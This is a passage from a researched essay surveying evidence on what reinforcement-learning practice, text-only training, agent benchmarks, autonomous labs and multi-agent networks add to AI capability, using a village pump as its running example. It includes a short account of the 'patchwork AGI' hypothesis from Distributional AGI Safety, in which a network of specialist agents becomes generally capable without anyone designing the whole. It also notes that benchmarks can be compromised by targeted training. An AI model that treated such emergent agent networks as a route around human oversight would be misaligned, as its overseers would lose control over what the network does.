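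A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its chance of success were 1 in 1,000, it would fail all 256 attempts about 77 percent of the time. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore also checked how probable the correct solutions were under the base model. A trained model with 4 billion parameters solved three problems from the 2025 AIME that neither its base model nor a conventionally trained version had solved. The base model gave very low probabilities to the 15 correct solutions, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found, though this result comes from only three problems.

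Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text most base models were trained on, so it is hard to say what practice added. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the training text. They pre-trained small models on made-up arithmetic stories that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, then trained them further on problems of various lengths. A solution counted only if every step was right.

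On problems of 2 to 10 operations, practice improved first-attempt accuracy but not the share solved within 128 attempts. It did increase that share on longer problems when the practice problems had 11 to 14 operations, slightly beyond the pre-training range. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats something like this as the current consensus. Practice makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and may produce new abilities just beyond that.

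Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pre-training text came from an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. If the setting made up 0.1 percent of the text or less, later practice did not carry over to it. At 1 percent, practice carried over even to 20-operation problems, although the text had shown only two-operation examples in that setting. If larger models behave the same way, practice can teach a model to reason through a complicated pump fault, as long as text has supplied at least the basic facts about pumps.

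*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training a model on small tasks it can already do gives it complex skills it lacked. Arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right 60 percent of the time. Its chance of getting them all right is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, so it would almost certainly fail in all of 256 attempts. If practice raises its accuracy to 95 percent per step, its chance of solving the whole problem becomes 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Some people would call this change sharpening, and others would call the same change a new ability.

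### The dispute in late 2026

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, checked whether base models really overtake trained ones. Of nine public trained models, only one narrowly met the statistical standard for being overtaken, and none did after a correction for testing so many. Limits on answer length had also distorted comparisons. With an 8,000-token limit, one base model ran out of room in 31 percent of attempts and its trained version in 12 percent, and unfinished attempts usually counted as wrong.

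Yang then tested models on 1,060 new problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. Two trained models with 7 billion parameters showed no statistically supported loss in up to 128 attempts. On average, training helped with hard problems. The losses came from the 2 to 3 percent of solvable problems on which training had made a model settle on one wrong answer. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

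*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) reconciles the two sides by offering a proof that the base model overtakes the trained one if and only if training does enough damage on the hardest problems. In November, however, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supported the sceptics, finding that in arithmetic, training changed which answers a model produced but not how it internally represented errors in reasoning.

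Nearly all of these experiments used exam-style questions. Yue and colleagues suggested that models might need to interact with an environment over many turns to learn something new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found evidence for this in agents that used tools on tasks with several connected parts. Training increased the range of tasks the agents could solve, mostly by improving their reasoning about information rather than their search for it.

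*KARL* (2026) reports a similar gain for an agent that searches for information. The agent's best score in two attempts was higher than its base model's best in sixteen. Sixteen attempts may be too few to show whether the base model would catch up, since Yang's base models may have needed as many as 60 to overtake the trained ones. Most of the models in this dispute are also far smaller than the leading systems, so the results are weak evidence of what practice adds to those systems.

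### Strong models that read only text

DeepSeek's model also allows a natural comparison between a model trained on text and one that also accepts images. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the base model's training data was only plain web pages and e-books. The finished R1 had further training on prepared examples and human preferences. In DeepSeek's published comparison, R1 scored 79.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, and OpenAI's o1, a model from the same period that accepts images, scored 79.2 percent. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and o1 scored 75.7. The gap was wider on short factual questions, where R1 scored 30.1 percent and o1 scored 47.0.

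o1's lead on facts should not be credited to images. OpenAI has not published the model's size or the details of its training data, and o1 may have trained on more text. The two companies also used different methods and amounts of reinforcement learning. R1's training data is an imperfect example of public text, because it included e-books, many of which are not free to read online, and web pages with a lot of code. Some pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 may have learned indirectly from systems that had trained on images.

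In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI says it trained only on text. This made a comparison within one company possible. On the same kind of science questions, the model came within two points of o4-mini, an OpenAI model that accepts images. But OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b using techniques from its more advanced models, so this comparison isn't clean either.

The two cases are good evidence that a model could match strong systems of 2025 on written mathematics and science without training on images. But training on images has little chance to help with written questions. A better test for the village would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with pictures and one without, and compare their advice to people repairing real pumps. R1 and gpt-oss-120b are also more than a year old, so we can't tell from them whether a text-only model would keep up with the leading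 systems of late 2026.

### Paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested models on tasks based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. A task might be to produce a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Experts compared each model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for its own GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced both.

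GDPval's format is close to the strict version of the claim, because the model receives a request and the relevant files and returns a finished product. It doesn't have to question a client or discover what is wrong. But these models had also practised on tasks with feedback, so their scores are better evidence for the middle version. They had been trained on images too, which makes the scores less direct evidence about learning from text. Patwardhan and colleagues found that giving models more context improved their work, which suggests that some failures came from missing information about the job.

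Whole projects were much harder. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and game design. Half of them had taken a person more than 11 hours. The best agent at the time produced work that a reasonable client would accept for 2.5 percent of the projects. The agents could use tools and inspect files but could not talk to the client, so this was a partial test of the loose version.

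The 2.5 percent figure is a year old, so it is not a reliable guide to the current level. GPT-6 Astra has since completed most of the freelance projects in the SWE-Clar test, but those were all software projects, and the agent could question a simulated client. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of visual and audio work. A system that learned only from text would be poorly suited to this work because, for example, it could write a program that draws an animation but could not watch the result.

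### Puzzles without instructions

A system can often use what it has read to do paid work, but reading helps much less with ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small interactive games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that the games come without instructions. A player has to experiment to discover the rules and the goal, then plan a series of moves, and can use what it learned on one level in the next. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the scoring compares how efficiently people and AI systems use their actions. So a system that wins only after a lot of aimless play gets little credit.

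People can solve all the games, but the best model at release scored 0.50 percent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes the gap to weaknesses in exploring, revising hypotheses and planning, as well as in reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation later measured 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra got that score with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. It scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context.

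These scores support the loose version of the claim, because the system has to find out things nobody told it, as it would at the village pump. The 37-point difference between the harnesses also suggests that some failures came from poor handling of earlier observations. If so, better software might make up part of the advantage a mechanic gets from remembering the well.

But a game responds at once and is easy to restart, while a wrong guess about a pump can leave a village without water for two weeks. The scores are also poor evidence about public text in particular, because the leading models also trained on images and because published facts are little help in the games. Some of the gain may have come from practice on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that earlier versions of the benchmark became vulnerable when training data began to target them, and we can't tell from the scores alone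 how much this happened again.

### Laboratories where a model chooses the experiment

Experiments with real materials are a harder test of the loose version. At A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix and heat powders, and software measures the products. Nathan Szymanski and colleagues described the lab in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023). The first recipes came from programs trained on published accounts of how chemists had made other materials. When a recipe failed, the software used the result to propose another.

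The team reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Recipes learned from the literature produced 35 of the 41, and the system made the other 6 only after learning from failures. This is a rare measurement of how much reading and trial each contributed.

Josh Leeman and colleagues disputed the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). They argued that the software had misinterpreted its X-ray measurements and that many of the products were probably known compounds. If they are right, the count of 41 is unreliable, and so is the breakdown of how many came from reading and how many from trial. It would also mean that running experiments is not enough if a system misidentifies what it has made.

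In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported using GPT-5 in a similar role. It designed mixtures for producing a protein outside living cells, and an automated laboratory tested them and returned the results. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein was 40 percent below the previous best. People had chosen the goal and built the laboratory, and the companies were reporting on their own products. A conventional search program can also improve a mixture over thousands of trials, so the result doesn't show how much GPT-5's training on text contributed.

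The village has one pump, and each repair takes two weeks to judge. Six rounds would take about three months and test six repairs, not 36,000, so a system would depend much more on good first guesses.

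## Many AI agents working together, from 2025

One village needs three months to test six repairs. A hundred villages could test 600 in that time, and the AI systems advising them could share the results. This possibility has revived the 1990s hope that a network might solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, now with AI agents in place of many of the people. Some researchers also argue that a single language model is already a kind of collective, because it condenses what millions of people have written.

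### A model as a record of other people's work

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that a large model is more like a library, a market or a bureaucracy than a mind. These institutions condense what many people know into a form others can use, as Hayek said prices do. A language model condenses an enormous amount of writing and can also rearrange it on request. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

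Condensing training text into a model loses a lot of information. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek's base model would take up about 1.3 terabytes, compared with about 60 for its training text. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. Such a model would be a good guide to the usual reasons pump seals fail, but a poorer one to an unusual fault in one district.

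They also argue that more data and computing power won't turn these models into intelligent agents. Libraries and markets are useful only because people can observe a changing world, revise their beliefs and set new goals. *AI as Social Technology*, a later restatement, calls it a category error to see large models as early versions of self-motivated agents.

The evidence for this is mostly historical analogy. The analogy explains well where a model's knowledge comes from, but it doesn't show what the model can do with it. Developers have since relied more on training with checked answers, and some models have proved theorems that no one had proved before.

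Farrell and colleagues also suggest building "society-like" groups of models that hold different perspectives and debate each other. Such groups might find gaps between fields that someone could bridge, which is close to what Swanson did with fish oil.

### General ability from a network of specialists

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. Each agent would have its own skills and tools, and would pass on any task that another agent could do better or more cheaply. In the paper's example, a lead agent that has to produce a financial report asks one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the revenue and profit figures, and another to write code that analyses the trends. The lead agent then combines the results.

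The network could form without anyone designing the whole of it. Most jobs don't need the most capable model, so customers would pay for cheaper, specialised agents. Shared message formats, such as the Agent2Agent protocol, would help agents find and use each other's skills. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes the market that might result, whether people build it on purpose or it arises by itself.

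The network might become generally capable gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced much better software for assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues would call a network a patchwork AGI if it routinely solved problems that no member could solve alone, in enough fields to count as general. People could belong to it in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the goals and people did only narrow jobs, such as looking into a well.

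Tomašev and colleagues make clear that this is a hypothesis about a future network. They support it with the uneven skills of current agents, the existence of small systems in which agents cooperate, and the example of companies, which do things no employee could do alone. They also note that most models could not reliably finish programming tasks that take a person three hours, but newer models can. A single agent with all the necessary tools could attempt every step of the financial report, so only an experiment can show whether dividing the work helps.

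### One agent against several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran such an experiment on six kinds of task, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with small groups in four arrangements:

- Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised group, a lead agent divided up the work and checked it.
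- In a decentralised group, all the agents discussed the task with each other.
- A hybrid group had a lead agent and some direct discussion.

Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps, so a group couldn't do better just by taking more steps. The table gives average results across the models.

| Task | Single agent, % success | Best group, % success | Best group, relative change | Worst group, relative change |
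|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralised) | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralised) | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralised) | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

On average, the groups did 0.3 percent worse than the single agent, but results varied greatly between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. In Minecraft, a single agent could build a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the result. The groups made each step a separate assignment and used up their effort on messages. Groups also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more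 than about 45 percent of the time.

Checking helped in some arrangements. By one estimate of the extra work that coordination failures caused, independent agents multiplied errors 17.2 times, and centralised groups only 4.4 times. The effect on task completion was far smaller, and groups failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

These groups had at most four agents, and the models date from 2025. The researchers' formula chose the best arrangement for 87 percent of the configurations they had held back, but it explained less than half of the variation in success. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that such principles come from tests without a user, and concludes that the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design when agents serve users. For the village, several agents could usefully search manuals and surveys at the same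 time, but diagnosing the pump is mostly sequential because the result of each test determines which test comes next.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents only, opened in January 2026. Within days, agents appeared to be founding a religion and debating their own consciousness, and some commentators saw the start of something like the awakening Vinge had imagined.

People were behind much of the activity on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts operating the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, an average of 88 agents per account. A flaw in the site also let people post as any agent.

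Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents were acting on their own. The software behind most agents wakes them every few hours, so their posts should come at fairly regular intervals, while a person can prompt an agent at any moment. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their average. An account that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, scores about 0.25. An account that posts at random times would score about 1. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

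Of the 55,932 agents active over fourteen days, 9,838 had posted often enough to classify. Only 15.3 percent of these looked autonomous, while 54.8 percent looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts produced 32 percent of all comments before the platform stopped them.

A 44-hour shutdown gave the method some support. Afterwards, someone had to reconnect each agent by hand, and 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. But timing is only indirect evidence, because a person can post on a schedule and an agent can post irregularly without help. Li also found no link between an account's timing and other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language. The percentages are therefore rough, and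 they count accounts rather than posts.

Other studies treat everything on Moltbook as the work of agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), for example, states that no human users take part. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded to social rewards and enforced their communities' norms, though they seldom had real conversations. If Li is even roughly right, humans produced some of this behaviour.

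Few of the posts led to any exchange, whoever wrote them. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed the public record from January to March, which contained 2.36 million posts and 3.16 million comments. It found that 93.5 percent of the posts got no reply, so the remaining 153,000 or so must have received an average of about 20 comments each. A few popular accounts attracted many commenters who didn't interact with each other. Two thirds of the agents also showed at least one sign of belonging to a coordinated set of accounts, such as duplicated posts.

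Lu and colleagues blame the way the agents were connected, not the ability of the models. In their experiments with 22 models, measures of group structure were nearly the same whichever model they used, but this is unsurprising because the researchers had fixed the pattern of discussion themselves. The choice of model evidently matters too, since under identical conditions the share of agents that adopted a proposed norm ranged across models from almost none to almost all.

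*Superminds Test* (Li, Li et al., 2026) measured Moltbook's collective intelligence by posting problems with known answers. Some were very difficult exam questions, some required combining facts from several agents, and some only required agents to continue counting. The forum did far worse on the exam questions than a leading model working alone. Most posts got no response, even when the task was counting. When agents did respond to the problems that required combining facts, they often combined them correctly.

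So connecting a very large number of agents does not automatically produce a problem-solver. This counts against the idea of a network becoming intelligent by accident, but it is weaker evidence against a patchwork AGI, because nobody on Moltbook assigned the test problems to suitable agents or paid for answers. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) reports that agents that shared a hard task did coordinate, and achieved things no single agent could.

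### A thousand agents that count as three

Even well-organised agents may add too little to each other's work, because they were trained on much the same text and many run on the same model. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in using copies of one model, since copies are less likely to have conflicting goals, but copies also tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose n agents estimate some quantity, the error of each has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together exactly. The variance of the group's average error is then

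(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

An average of m independent agents would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that the group is worth:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

For 1,000 agents with r = 0.3, m is 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3. Ten agents already give 2.7, so the other 990 add only about 0.6. m can't exceed 1/r, however large the group, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows for panels of AI judges.

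Measured correlations are about this size. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. A majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Kohli estimated that equally accurate independent models would have reached about 94 percent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

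The correct answer in that test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and some sentences were ambiguous, so a few "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, on a different task with fixed right answers. By a rougher estimate, panels of people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the sentence tests. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.52 among five models on a software-classification task, which makes the five equivalent to about 1.6 independent judges.

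Models also tend to pick the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. This suggests that future models may share even more mistakes, although the models tested are now old.

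Shared training text is a likely cause, but neither of these comparisons measured how much text the models shared. Similar designs and training methods could also produce similar errors. Some errors also coincide because a question is hard for every model, though Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

Discussion can make the problem worse, as it did for the students in Zurich. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested groups of up to 30 agents. On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 agents that only reconsidered their own answers produced about as much variety as six independent agents. When they could see each other's answers, the equivalent number of independent agents stayed near 1.8. Some of the lost variety was harmless, because discussion also led agents to replace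 wrong answers with right ones. But agents improved about as much when they reconsidered their answers alone.

### When agents write the Web

Agents also publish text, and later models may train on it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that repeating this over several generations can lead to what researchers call model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts that rare events vanished from the models' output and their behaviour narrowed.

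Rare facts can disappear when models learn from text written by other models. Suppose one pump report in 1,000 mentions an unusual fault, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 new reports. The chance that none of them mentions the fault is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If that happened, a model trained only on those reports would never learn of the fault, and neither would later models trained only on its output. Human reports could reintroduce the fault if developers kept including them in the training data.

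Later studies also find that the mixture of real and synthetic data matters, but they differ on how much. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic text, while a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *Context Collapse* cites a theoretical result that even 0.1 percent of synthetic data can stop further data from improving a model. In large-scale experiments, however, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no harm from one round of training on a mixture of natural text and text that a model had rephrased, although textbook-style text written by a model did raise the loss. Because they covered only one round, these experiments would not detect damage that builds up over many rounds.

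The essay *Dream machine* (2026) describes the evidence of model collapse in recently released models as mixed. Most companies haven't disclosed how much AI-written text they filter out, so outsiders can't tell whether the danger is small or the filtering is good. Moltbook added very little AI-written text. Even at 200 tokens per message, its posts and comments came to about 1.1 billion tokens, less than 0.001 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of usable human text.

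A more immediate danger is false confirmation. Weak pieces of evidence add up to a strong case only if they are largely independent. If ten agents running the same model write ten articles that repeat one guess, the articles together provide little more evidence than one would. A person or model that finds them on ten websites may not be able to tell that they all repeat the same guess from the same model.

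### Checks, tools and measurements

The effective-number formula describes agents that vote on the same question or average their answers. It matters less when agents divide up a search and something outside the group can recognise success. If one agent in 1,000 finds a valid proof, a proof checker can pick it out, and the 999 failures do no harm. The agents may still share a blind spot that makes them all miss the proof.

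Weaker checks can help too. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that an agent with a correct step can support it with an argument that other agents can verify. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that examining agents' reasoning works better than counting their votes.

Using different models is a less certain remedy. Mixing models from three families was the only change Bertalanič and Fortuna tried that raised the limit on a group's variety. But Kohli found that models from different companies made errors almost as similar as models from the same company did. The two tests used different models and measured different things, but using models from several companies evidently doesn't guarantee independence. If developers could halve the correlation among Kohli's nine models to about 0.2,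 the panel would be equivalent to 3.5 independent judges instead of 2.2.

Separate measurements help more because they add information that was not in the training text. A hundred agents in a hundred villages could run the same model and still learn different things about their wells. If seals failed within weeks wherever villagers found sand and lasted a year elsewhere, comparing the villages would reveal a pattern that no manual had stated. Publishing the results would also let later models learn from them.

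The agents might still all misread their results in the same way. Perhaps the sandy wells also have the oldest pumps, and every agent blames the sand. Fitting intake screens in a randomly chosen half of the sandy wells would help to show whether sand is the cause. That test would also put the network clearly within the loose version of the claim, because the decisive facts would come from the wells and not from anything the agents had read.
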